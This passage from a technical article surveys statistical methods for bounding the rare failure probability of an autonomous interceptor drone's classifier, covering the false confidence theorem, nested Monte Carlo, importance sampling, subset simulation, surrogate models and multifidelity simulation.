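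Balch and colleagues prove the false confidence theorem, which applies to any method that turns data into an ordinary continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. For any true value, and any confidence level and frequency below 100%, there is a false statement about the quantity to which the method will give at least that much confidence at least that often. The proof uses an interval around the true value that is so small that the distribution almost never puts more than, say, 1% of its weight there. The statement "the value lies outside this interval" is false, but it almost always gets at least 99% confidence because probabilities must add up to one.

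Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the statements affected by the theorem matter. Nobody bases a decision on the claim that a mean does not lie between 3.365 and 3.375. The claim that two satellites will not collide does matter, and it is vulnerable because a collision requires the distance between them to fall within a small, limited region.

Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, looked for other statements vulnerable to false confidence. The effect was mild for the mean of a normal distribution and shrank as data accumulated, but it was severe for the ratio of two means. When the true ratio was 10 and each quantity was observed 100 times, the Bayesian distribution gave the interval from 6 to 14 a probability of 5% or less in over 80% of simulated data sets. They connect the extreme cases with non-linear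 functions of several unknowns, and the failure probability of a complicated weapons simulator is usually such a function.

Dilution affects the interceptor example less than the satellites, because every margin below zero is a failure, however far below. If the engineers became less certain in both directions, so that the mean could lie anywhere between 2 and 5, the flat average would rise from $3.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2.8 \times 10^{-3}$. But if only the upper limit moved, from 4 to 6, the average would fall to $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ while the worst case stayed the same. Dilution would be serious for a weapon that fails only within a narrow band of some fixed quantity, such as an unmeasured camera offset. For a band 0.2 units wide, the chance that the weapon is defective is 20% under a flat distribution over one unit but 2% under one over ten units, so the weapon looks ten times safer when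 the engineers know less.

Statisticians disagree about the remedy. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept that the Bayesian calculation misleads here but favour confidence distributions, whose intervals are built to contain the true value at the stated rate. They simulated two satellites that were only just on a collision course, with 100,000 data sets at each noise level. The Bayesian confidence in safety rose with the noise, while the confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in safety for only 5% of the data sets. They claim that their method avoids false confidence, at least for statements about intervals.

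Balch and colleagues go further and drop the rule that confidence in a statement and confidence in its opposite must add up to one. They recommend that operators draw a confidence region around each satellite's estimated position and manoeuvre whenever the two regions overlap. Regions of four standard deviations would keep the collision rate to at most about 0.23%, provided the tracking errors behave as assumed. However, operators with poor tracking would make many unnecessary manoeuvres or have to gather more data.

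NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman acknowledge in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that the collision probability can create a false sense of safety, but conclude that operators deciding whether to manoeuvre should treat diluted probabilities like any others. Cunen and colleagues explain that experienced analysts use the probability to pick out dangerous approaches, not to guarantee that the rest are safe. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) complain that many proposed replacements are worked out only in theory and don't address the practical difficulties.

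The operators' defence does not carry over to weapons. An official who fields a weapon because its calculated failure probability is low is using the number as a guarantee of safety, and dilution undermines that use. The theorem shows that judgements made with 99% belief in a weapon's safety need not be right 99% of the time. It does not prove that a Bayesian decision is irrational, given the beliefs that went into it.

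### When separation itself misleads

Separating chance from ignorance can also produce a misleading range. *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* (Jyrkama and Pandey, 2015) demonstrates this with a nuclear plant pipe that leaks once a crack has formed and grown through its 40-millimetre wall. The time until a crack forms typically varies over decades, and the crack then takes about eight months to grow through the wall. Both times are random, with known distributions. The average time to a leak is 437 months, and about half of such pipes will have leaked by then.

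Jyrkama and Pandey arbitrarily treated the time until a crack forms as epistemic. They drew a value for it, held it fixed while they simulated the crack growth many times, and repeated this with new values. For nearly every value, the probability of a leak by 437 months came out close to 0 or close to 1. This makes the probability look almost completely unknown, although it is known to be about one half. When they held the growth rate fixed instead, the probabilities fell within a narrow range. The width of the range depended on which variable they held fixed, so they call such limits sensitivity bounds rather than bounds on the probability.

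The same mistake is easy to make with the interceptor. Suppose its mean margin were known to be 3.5, and its chance variation came from light and clutter, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. The combined standard deviation would be 1, so the failure probability would be exactly $\Phi(-3.5)$, or $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$. An analyst who held the light fixed at values up to two standard deviations from its average would report failure probabilities from practically zero to $7.7 \times 10^{-4}$. That range would show how much the light matters, but no experiment could narrow it, because the light changes with every engagement.

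Jyrkama and Pandey conclude that neither input uncertainty nor its separation into aleatory and epistemic parts affects the uncertainty in the failure probability, which comes only from the finite number of simulation runs. This holds only if the model is right and the distributions of its inputs are known exactly. They accept the two-stage calculation when the parameters of those distributions are unknown. The interceptor's unknown mean is such a parameter, so their objection does not apply to the interceptor's failure-probability range. When a simulator has dozens of uncertain inputs, however, analysts have dozens of chances to hold fixed something that really varies.

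## How are the bounds computed when failures are rare?

The interceptor example assumes a normal margin with a known standard deviation, so a formula gives its failure-probability range. Engineers have to run a real simulator because it has no such formula. They usually get the range with nested Monte Carlo, which runs a loop of simulated engagements inside a loop over the unknowns.

### Nested Monte Carlo and its cost

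The procedure has five steps:

1. List every quantity that stays the same from one engagement to the next but whose value nobody knows, and give each an interval.
2. Pick one value for each of these quantities. Together the values make up a setting.
3. Hold the setting fixed and simulate $N$ engagements, with new light, clutter and viewing angles each time. Record the share that end in a wrongful attack.
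4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $M$ settings.
5. Report the lowest and the highest share.

The inner loop, step 3, reproduces chance. The outer loop over settings covers ignorance.

A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, so each inner loop needs about $100/p$ runs. At the favourable end of the interceptor's range, where the failure probability is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, that is about 3.2 million runs. A hundred settings with that failure probability need 316 million runs. If a run lasts one minute, the whole calculation takes about 600 processor-years, or about three weeks on 10,000 processors, and engineers would have to repeat it whenever the weapon's software changed.

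Analysts can reduce the computation by stopping each inner loop at its hundredth failure. When the mean is 3, that takes about 74,000 runs. For a hundred evenly spaced means, the total falls to about 78 million runs, or 150 processor-years. Most of those runs are for the favourable settings, which matter least to someone worried about wrongful attacks.

### Importance sampling

Plain Monte Carlo spends nearly all its runs on engagements that go well. In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they expect them to occur, then weight each run to correct for this. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of the conditions $x$, and $g(x)$ the density that the engineers sample from instead. The estimate is

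$$\hat p = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1_F(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)},$$

where $\mathbf 1_F(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. A condition that appears a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average for any $g$ that can produce every failing condition, but its relative standard error depends heavily on the choice:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac1N\left(\frac{E_g\!\left[\mathbf 1_F\,(f/g)^2\right]}{p^2}-1\right)},$$

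where $E_g$ is the average over draws from $g$.

Suppose the interceptor's mean margin is 4 and engineers can sample the margin directly. If they sample it from a normal distribution centred on zero, half the runs fail, and a run with margin $x$ gets the weight $e^{4x-8}$. The term in brackets is then about 4.5, so 450 runs give a 10% error, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million.

The ideal $g$ is the distribution of conditions given that the weapon fails, which *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) writes as $f(x)\,\mathbf 1_F(x)/p$. Every run drawn from it would fail and have weight $p$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But computing this density requires knowing $p$, the probability being estimated, so engineers can only approximate it.

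A real simulator draws light, clutter and angles rather than margins, so engineers have to guess which combinations are dangerous, and the output may not show when they guess wrong. Suppose the classifier fails whenever the scene is more than four standard deviations brighter or darker than average, which happens in $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ of engagements. Engineers who think only of glare centre their draws on very bright scenes. They get an estimate of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with an apparent error of 10%, even though they have missed the half of the failures that occur in dark scenes.

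### Subset simulation

Subset simulation requires less guesswork. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it for tall buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes, according to Zuev's *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015). The method replaces one rare event with a sequence of events, each fairly likely given the one before. Zuev illustrates this with coin flips. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, but each further head has a probability of one half.

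For a weapon, the event $F_k$ is a margin below some threshold $b_k$, and the thresholds step down to zero, so that the last event $F_m$ is failure itself. Then

$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

Engineers start with, say, 1,000 ordinary runs and sort them by margin. They set $b_1$ so that the worst 100 runs lie below it, which makes the estimate of $P(F_1)$ one tenth. To get more engagements with margins below $b_1$, they start a chain from each of these 100 runs. At each step they change the conditions slightly at random and run the simulator again. An acceptance rule preserves the conditions' original relative probabilities, and if a change would lift the margin back above $b_1$, the chain keeps its previous conditions. After 900 steps across all the chains, they have 1,000 engagements below $b_1$, which they sort to find $b_2$. They repeat this until at least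 100 of the 1,000 engagements in a batch fail. The estimated failure probability is $0.1^{m-1}$ times the share that fail in the last batch.

When the interceptor's mean is 4, the thresholds are about 2.7, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.3. About 32% of the last batch fail, so the estimated failure probability is $0.1^4 \times 0.32 = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, after 4,600 runs.

Every level contributes some error. If $p_k$ is the conditional probability at level $k$, with $n$ independent runs per level and independent levels, the relative errors combine as

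$$\delta^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^m \frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}.$$

For the interceptor, this gives an error of 20%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 17,500 runs. In practice the error is larger, because successive engagements in a chain resemble each other and each level starts from the one before. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for a statistical software library, treats the error for independent levels as a lower bound that is often close to the truth. The upper bound assumes that the levels' errors are all in the same direction, which would give 43% for the interceptor.

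A failure ten times rarer adds only one level, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need ten times as many runs. But the simulator must report a margin, because engineers can't sort runs by how close they came to failure if the only output is pass or fail.

The method also depends on the early runs leading towards all the failures. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, warns that the method makes non-obvious assumptions about the shape of the failure region, and asks for ways to check them. For example, a weapon's margin might shrink steadily as clutter thickens but collapse without warning at one rare sun angle. The worst 100 of the first 1,000 runs would then come from thick clutter, and the later runs might never reach that sun angle. Plain Monte Carlo is slow but robust, and Zuev reports that engineers often use it to check other methods.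 For the interceptor, a check at the unfavourable end of the range would take 74,000 runs, far fewer than at the favourable end.

A recent test suggests that the stated error of such estimates also needs checking. Nikolov and Hristov (2026), in *Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability*, adapt the method to simulators whose output carries numerical error. An earlier version assumed that the levels were independent. They replaced that assumption with Fréchet's bounds, so the estimate became a p-box. They tested it on a formula with two separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 0.0066, using 1,000 samples a level and two to six levels. They repeated the calculation 100 times at one setting of the numerical error. The target was a subset simulation estimate from the error-free formula. The 95% intervals contained it in 51 of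 the repeats, compared with fewer than ten for the earlier version. Dropping the independence assumption helped a lot, but the intervals were still much too narrow.

### Finding the worst setting

Reducing the computation in the inner loop does not help if the outer loop never samples the worst setting. With ten unknowns, the chance that a random setting lies in the worst tenth of every interval is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion.

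Settings outside that corner can be nearly as bad, so this number overstates the practical loss, but the loss is still large. Suppose ten unknowns each lower the interceptor's mean by between 0 and 0.1, so that it again lies between 3 and 4. In a hundred random settings, harmless values of some unknowns offset harmful values of others, and the means typically run from 3.27 to 3.73. The highest and lowest computed failure probabilities then differ by a factor of less than 6, whereas the true factor is 43. Even with a million random settings, the lowest mean would typically be about 3.11, where the failure probability is two thirds of the true maximum.

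Schöbi and Sudret found the same effect in a truss, a frame of bars that fails if it sags more than 29 millimetres in the middle. The truss carries seven random loads, and the mean and standard deviation of each are known only to within an interval, so there are fourteen unknowns. Hurtado had earlier sampled the outer loop at random and put the failure probability between 0.0032 and 0.024. The actual range is 0.00025 to 0.076, so random sampling understated the worst case by a factor of three and overstated the best case by a factor of 13.

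Sometimes engineers can work out which settings give the highest and lowest failure probabilities. Heavier and more variable loads always make the truss sag more often, so two inner loops give the whole range, one with every mean and standard deviation at its upper limit and one with each at its lower limit. If engineers know that each of ten unknowns acts in one direction but not which, they can try all 1,024 combinations of upper and lower limits. These combinations can miss the extremes when an effect reverses within an interval. In another of Schöbi and Sudret's examples, an oscillator on springs, the failure probability is highest when the average force pushes to one side and lowest when it is close to zero, in the middle of its interval. A classifier might likewise do worst at a moderate dust density that makes a bird look like a drone.

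### Searching for it with an optimiser

The most direct remedy is to replace random settings with a search, in which each result guides the choice of the next setting. Schöbi and Sudret do this with two surrogates, which are fast statistical approximations fitted to a limited number of slow runs. The first approximates the simulator and is fitted to a dozen runs, with more added where its prediction of whether the system fails is least certain. The second approximates the failure probability as a function of the unknowns. They use it to choose the next setting, balancing how bad a setting looks against how little is known about it. Because all settings share the first surrogate, each setting after the first needs few new simulator runs.

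| Test case | Kind of p-box | Computed failure-probability range | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with two inputs | parametric | 0.00016 to 0.011 | about 15 for each end |
| | free | 0.000076 to 0.013 | about 15 |
| Oscillator, six inputs | parametric | 0.0024 to 0.0090 | 197 for each end |
| | free | 0.00067 to 0.016 | 132 |
| Truss, seven loads | parametric | 0.00026 to 0.076 | about 142 for each end |
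| | free | 0.00024 to 0.092 | 118 |

All the estimates are within about 7% of reference values from a million or more samples. For the truss, the search found the worst setting on the 16th try and the best on the 38th. The method saves many runs on these test systems, but they respond smoothly to a handful of inputs. A weapon's classifier takes in a whole image and may change its answer abruptly, so a hundred or so runs would probably not be enough.

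An optimiser can also stop at a setting that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Crespo, Giesy and Kenny (2012) point out in *A Unifying Framework to Uncertainty Quantification of Polynomial Systems* that the reported range is then too narrow, as it is when engineers try too few random settings.

### Reusing one set of runs

If the unknowns affect only how often conditions occur, engineers can estimate every setting from the same runs. Suppose they have made $N$ runs with conditions drawn from $f(x \mid \theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is one setting. For any other setting $\theta$,

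$$\hat p(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1_F(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i\mid\theta)}{f(x_i\mid\theta_0)}.$$

This is importance sampling, with the existing runs used as the samples from $g$. If engineers can sample the interceptor's margin directly, the 450 runs centred on zero give the failure probability to within 10% at every mean from 3 to 4, so the outer loop needs no new runs.

The choice of $\theta_0$ affects how many runs are needed. About 78,000 ordinary runs at a mean of 3 are enough to estimate the failure probability at a mean of 4 to within 10%. Estimating the probability at 3 from runs at 4 to the same accuracy takes 3.4 million runs, compared with 74,000 direct runs at 3. It is therefore better to run the simulations under the more dangerous distribution. The weights also become erratic when many inputs shift at once. If ten independent normal inputs each move by one standard deviation,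 the average squared weight is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and a few runs dominate the total. Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation*, note that an existing reweighting method also loses accuracy when the input distributions vary widely.

Reweighting does not work for a constant inside the simulator, such as signal loss in dust, because changing it changes the outcome of every run. Luo and colleagues propose a single-loop method that can handle such constants. They give the unknowns an artificial distribution, vary them along with the chance quantities, and calculate the distribution of outcomes for each value of the unknowns. The artificial distribution determines only where the runs fall. The method does not average over it, and so avoids the problem with flat distributions. Their tests include a crash box, which is a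 car part that crumples in a collision, and a structure in an earthquake. For rare failures with many unknowns, however, few runs will fall near any particular values of the unknowns, including the worst ones.

### Analytic bounds and random sets

Crespo and colleagues avoid sampling altogether. Their method applies when the margin is a polynomial in the uncertain quantities. For a polynomial $\sum_j a_j u^j$ of degree $n$, with $u$ between 0 and 1, they calculate the Bernstein coefficients

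$$b_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \frac{\binom{i}{j}}{\binom{n}{j}}\,a_j .$$

On an interval, a polynomial always lies between its smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients. For example, the margin $u^2-u+0.3$ is never less than 0.05, but its coefficients for $u$ between 0 and 1 are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, and the negative coefficient means the first test cannot rule out a failure. If the analyst cuts the interval in half, the coefficients are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 for the first half and the reverse for the second. All are positive, which proves that no value of $u$ in the interval causes a failure.

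With several variables, the intervals become boxes. Crespo and colleagues label each box safe, failing or undecided, and split the undecided ones. The total probability of the failing boxes is a lower bound on the failure probability, and one minus the total for the safe boxes is an upper bound. When some variables are fixed unknowns, they calculate these bounds for each part of the unknowns' range and refine only the parts that could still contain the best or worst setting. The method therefore cannot miss the worst setting, and more computing always tightens the bounds. In an example with one random and one unknown variable, the failure probability was between 0.077 and 0.97. When they swapped the roles of the two variables, the bounds were 0.018 and 0.75, and the method found two separate candidates for the best setting.

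Neither example involves rare failures. To bound a probability near $3 \times 10^{-5}$, analysts would have to shrink the undecided boxes until their total probability was below that value. The number of coefficients also grows exponentially with the number of variables, including random ones. A polynomial of degree 5 in each of ten variables has about 60 million coefficients per box. A simulator containing a neural network is not a polynomial. Analysts could enclose it between two polynomials, but the gap between them would widen the bounds, and more computing could not remove that extra width. If they fit a polynomial to sample runs instead, the bounds are no longer guaranteed.

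Subset simulation can also compute ranges for free p-boxes. In *Estimation of the lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure*, Alvarez, Uribe and Hurtado (2018) use it to find each end of the range. They work with random sets, a framework that covers p-boxes, intervals and Dempster-Shafer structures. Other standard methods for failure probabilities would work too. Every draw requires a search for the best or worst margin. If each search took 50 simulator runs, the interceptor's 4,600 runs would become 230,000.

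The resulting bounds can also be too loose. *Tighter bounds on the probability of failure* (Alvarez, Hurtado and Ramírez, 2017) shows that random-set bounds are wider than necessary and gives conditions under which the excess disappears. For Schöbi and Sudret's oscillator, treating the p-boxes as free lowered the bottom of the true range by a factor of 3.4 and raised the top by a factor of 1.8. That extra width is unnecessary if the engineers know the shape of the distributions.

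### When noise widens the range

An incomplete search makes the range too narrow, and an overlooked kind of failure makes the upper bound too low. Sampling error in the inner loop usually widens the range, because engineers report the highest and lowest of many noisy estimates. Suppose the interceptor's mean were known exactly, so that all hundred settings had the same failure probability. With a 10% standard error in each estimate, the highest would typically be about 25% above the true value and the lowest about 25% below it. The reported range would span a factor of 1.7 even though there was no epistemic uncertainty.

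Short inner loops are worse. With 10,000 runs per setting and a mean of 4, about 73% of settings would produce no failures, so the range would start at zero. A sparse outer loop narrows the range and a short inner loop widens it, so the two errors can partly cancel and leave a range that looks reasonable.

Engineers can remove most of the upward bias in the upper bound by running the worst setting again with fresh random draws. The new estimate still has sampling error, which can make it too low. If the standard error is 10%, adding two standard errors would raise the interceptor's upper bound from $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$. Using the same random draws for every setting also helps, because sampling noise then tends to shift all the estimates together instead of spreading them apart.

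When the bounds on a failure probability are wide because little is known about the tail, better computing cannot narrow them. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) describes a method for computing the tightest bounds that follow from averages and similar summary statistics for parts of each input's range. In one test, the bounds were 9.2% and 11.8% when the true failure probability was 10%. With the failure threshold moved so that the true probability was about 1 in 1,000, the bounds were 4 in a million and 6.7 in 1,000, which differ by a factor of almost 1,700.

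## What error do surrogates and cheaper simulators add?

Even the efficient methods need hundreds or thousands of simulator runs. When the best simulator is too slow for that, engineers replace most of its runs with a surrogate or a faster simulator, which adds its own error.

### From crude to detailed simulators

The crudest simulator of the interceptor would use a formula for the chance of detecting an object at a given distance and dust density, and a table for the classifier's answer, with no images. A more detailed simulator renders the image that the camera would receive and passes it to the drone's real classification software, an arrangement called software-in-the-loop. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the software also runs on the drone's own computer. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) describes a set-up in which cables connect a small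 drone's real onboard computer to a PC that simulates the flight.

Simulators that need little computation allow many runs but include less of what can go wrong than detailed ones. For spacecraft, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends textbook equations of motion for the first Monte Carlo tests, then detailed models checked against spacecraft data. Air-combat software has followed a similar path. A US programme manager told Aerospace America that in earlier flights of an AI-controlled F-16, the software had "perfect" information and engaged simulations instead of using live sensors. In the follow-on programme, BAE Systems will use machine learning to build models of sensors, electronic-warfare systems and weapons, according to Design & Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands \$4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy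 Program*.

Simplified and detailed simulators often disagree about failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both kinds, using two self-driving systems. The simplified simulators modeled sensing and vehicle motion in less detail and ran 1.8 to 4 times as fast. The two kinds gave the same result in 62% of scenarios for one system and 79% for the other, mostly because both reported a pass. The simplified simulators reported only 11% of the failures found by the detailed ones for one system and 25% for the other. Many scenarios came from a deliberate search for failures, so these figures are not rates for ordinary driving. Still, a simulator that leaves out the sensor cannot reproduce a failure that starts in the sensor, as the interceptor's would.

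### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate does not simulate the engagement at all. It interpolates between runs of the detailed simulator. Many engineers use a Gaussian process, also called Kriging, which treats the unknown margins as normally distributed and assumes that similar conditions give similar margins. Suppose engineers have run the detailed simulator under $n$ sets of conditions and obtained the margins $y$. For new conditions $x$, the surrogate gives a predicted margin $\hat m(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$:

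$$\hat m(x) = m_0 + k_x^{\top}K^{-1}(y-m_0), \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}K^{-1}k_x.$$

Here $m_0$ is the margin the engineers expect before any runs, and $k(x,x')$ is the covariance they assume between the margins under two sets of conditions. The matrix $K$ holds the covariances among the completed runs, and $k_x$ holds those between the new conditions and each run.

For example, suppose the engineers expect a margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and a single run gives a margin of 1. For conditions similar to that run's, with a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate predicts 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.44. For very different conditions, with a correlation of 0.1, it predicts 2.8 with a standard deviation of almost 1, which is close to what the engineers expected before the run.

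These formulas reproduce the result of every completed run exactly and assign it zero uncertainty, which is wrong for a simulator whose results vary even when its inputs stay the same. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated an identical run 30 times and got varying results even without sensor noise, because parts of the software ran out of sync and one of its solvers was non-deterministic. Engineers can account for this variation by adding a noise variance to the diagonal of $K$.

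Active learning, which Schöbi and Sudret use in their search for the worst setting, chooses where to run the detailed simulator next. Engineers draw a large random sample of conditions and calculate, for each, the probability that the surrogate has put the margin on the wrong side of zero,

$$P_m(x) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\hat m(x)|}{s(x)}\right).$$

Active-learning methods run the simulator at the conditions where the surrogate is most likely to get the sign of the margin wrong, and so confuse failure with success. They then refit the surrogate and repeat. If the surrogate's uncertainty is normally distributed, a predicted margin of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign. For a predicted margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 0.13%. The next run therefore uses the first set of conditions, although the standard deviation is five times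 larger at the second.

The rule saves runs by skipping conditions that look safe, so it can miss a sudden collapse of the margin at one rare sun angle, as subset simulation can. Suppose the surrogate, fitted to runs at other angles, predicts a margin of 3 at that angle with a standard deviation of 0.5. The calculated chance of wrongly classifying that angle as safe is about one in a billion, so the procedure will not run the simulator there.

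### Small errors in the tail

If the surrogate puts every margin 0.1 too high or too low, the error is small compared with the chance variation, which has a standard deviation of 1. Its effect on the failure probability is much larger, and it grows with the distance between the mean and failure:

| Mean margin | True failure probability | Surrogate 0.1 too high | Surrogate 0.1 too low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
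| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00097 | 0.0019 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.000021 | 0.000048 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.00000017 | 0.00000048 | 2.8 |

A shift of $\varepsilon$ in the margin multiplies the failure probability by roughly $e^{\mu\varepsilon}$, where $\mu$ is the mean margin, so the same shift causes a larger relative error when the weapon is safer. To estimate the failure probability to within 10%, the surrogate's margins must be accurate to within about 0.03 when $\mu = 3$ and 0.02 when $\mu = 4$.

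Random errors matter far less than a shift. If the surrogate's error varied independently between engagements with a standard deviation of 0.1, the failure probability would rise by only about 5% at a mean of 3 and 9% at a mean of 4. But a surrogate tends to make the same mistake under similar conditions, so its error near the boundary is closer to a shift. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) warns that Monte Carlo on a surrogate inherits this bias.

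A small average error also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the failure probability. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) cites a proof that sampling a surrogate directly can give wrong failure probabilities however accurate the surrogate is. For example, a surrogate could be exact for every safe engagement but return a margin of 0.01 for every failure. When the mean margin is 3, its average error is 0.0004, which would look excellent in a general accuracy test. But its estimated failure probability is zero, because it never returns a negative margin.

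### Carrying the error as a range

One remedy is to treat the surrogate's error as another epistemic uncertainty, since more runs of the detailed simulator would reduce it. If engineers can show that the surrogate's margins are accurate to within 0.1, the interceptor's mean could appear to be anywhere from 2.9 to 4.1. The failure probability then ranges from $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{-3}$, a factor of 90 instead of 43. An error of 0.02 would raise the factor only to 50.

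A Gaussian process supplies such a range itself. Schöbi and Sudret calculate an upper failure probability as the share of sampled conditions for which $\hat m - 2s$ is below zero, and a lower one as the share for which $\hat m + 2s$ is below zero. They add runs until the two differ by less than 5% of the estimate. These limits are reliable only if the margin is as smooth as the surrogate assumes. At the sun angle above, $\hat m - 2s$ is 2, so even the upper failure probability leaves out the collapse.

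### Letting the cheap model steer

The other remedy is to use the fast model only to make runs of the slow one more informative. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) reviews two ways to do this.

Multi-fidelity importance sampling starts by running the cheap model many times and collecting the conditions under which it fails. Engineers fit a probability density $q$ to those conditions and use it for ordinary importance sampling, so the cheap model supplies the guess about where failures lie. They run the detailed simulator on conditions drawn from $q$ and weight each failure by $f/q$, where $f$ is the real density of conditions. With $\mathbf 1_F$ for the detailed simulator's verdict, the average of the estimate is

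$$E_q[\hat p] = \int \mathbf 1_F(x)\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf 1_F(x)f(x)\,dx = p.$$

Since $q$ cancels, the fast model's errors affect only the variance. Suppose a fast model of the interceptor overestimates every margin by one unit, and the true mean is 4. Used alone, it would underestimate the failure probability by a factor of 110. If the engineers can sample the margin directly and use the fast model only to centre their draws, they need about 710 detailed runs for a 10% error, compared with 450 for draws centred on the true boundary.

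As in any importance sampling, $q$ must be able to produce every failing condition. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) ensures this by drawing a share of the conditions from $f$ itself. That keeps the estimate unbiased, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the surrogate misses a kind of failure that occurs with probability $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, and engineers make 500 runs, with a tenth of the conditions drawn from $f$. They would see that kind of failure in about one study in 630. That study's estimate would be far too high, and the others would leave the failure out.

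The second way, control variates, uses pairs of runs. Engineers run both simulators on the same $n$ random engagements, and the cheap one on a larger set of $M$ that includes them. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \hat p_0(n) + \beta\left[\hat p_1(M) - \hat p_1(n)\right],$$

where $\hat p_0$ is the detailed simulator's share of failures, $\hat p_1$ is the cheap one's, and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. If the $n$ engagements happened to be unusually hard for the cheap simulator, they were probably hard for the detailed one too, and the bracket lowers the estimate. Both terms in the bracket have the same average, so the correction is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased, however poor the cheap simulator is. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance is

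$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1-\left(1-\frac nM\right)\rho^2\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two simulators' verdicts.

Two simulators can have closely correlated margins but differ on which rare runs fail. If both have a mean margin of 4 and their margins have a correlation of 0.95, only about half of one's failures are also failures in the other. The correlation $\rho$ between their pass/fail results is then about 0.5, so control variates reduce the variance by at most a quarter. In the better of Sorokin and colleagues' cases, the less detailed simulator found 25% of the detailed one's failures, and only 9% of the failures it reported were confirmed. If those shares held for rare failures, $\rho$ would be about 0.15 and the variance would fall by about 2%.

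The cheap runs also cost something. If each costs a fraction $c$ of a detailed run, Chaudhuri and Willcox's formula for the best split of a fixed budget gives a variance of

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\sqrt{c}\right)^2$$

times that of plain Monte Carlo. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $c = 0.01$, that is 28%. But a cheap simulator that is only four times as fast is worth using only if $\rho$ is above 0.8, and one that is 1.8 times as fast only if it is above 0.96. Chaudhuri and Willcox recommend control variates when the cheap model follows the detailed one everywhere, and importance sampling when a small region of rare events dominates the estimate. Most weapon failures are of the second kind.

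### What a test on self-driving software saved

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, tried the steering approach at Waymo, a self-driving car company. They had 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, each with 32 simulated replays. They defined a near-accident as a projected time to collision below a threshold, set so that 1% of the stretches qualified. Their faster simulation used 5 of the 32 replays. They compressed each scene to 12 numbers, because a Gaussian process needs much more computation with many inputs, and fitted the surrogate using the computing time of 50 full simulations. They used it to choose about 2,245 stretches for full simulation, and weighted the results to keep the estimated rate unbiased.

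The standard error was about 9% of the rate. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 11,600 full simulations to match it, so steering saved about 80% of them. The variance was about five times smaller than with plain sampling. Sinha and colleagues report a factor of 15, but their Monte Carlo baseline chose stretches by random scores, which is less precise than plain sampling. Nearly all of the gain came from the surrogate. A version without the cheaper simulator estimated the rate about as precisely, though it found 39% of the near-accidents instead of 51%.

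A rate of 1% is also far from rare. At the favourable end of the interceptor's range, 44,911 engagements would contain one or two failures, too few for a surrogate to learn from.

Sorokin and colleagues used pairs of simulators to search for failures, not to estimate a failure rate. They trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, and ran the more detailed one only when the classifier predicted disagreement. This method used 3,085 runs of the detailed simulator, 31% fewer than testing with that simulator alone, and found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures. For the two systems they report, 16% to 20% of a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator failed when rerun in the detailed one.

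### Agreement with the most detailed simulator

"Unbiased" here means unbiased with respect to the detailed simulator's own failure probability. If that simulator treats dust as an even haze and puts every margin half a unit too high, a weapon with a true mean margin of 3 appears to have one of 3.5. Both remedies then give a failure probability of $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$, about a sixth of the true value.

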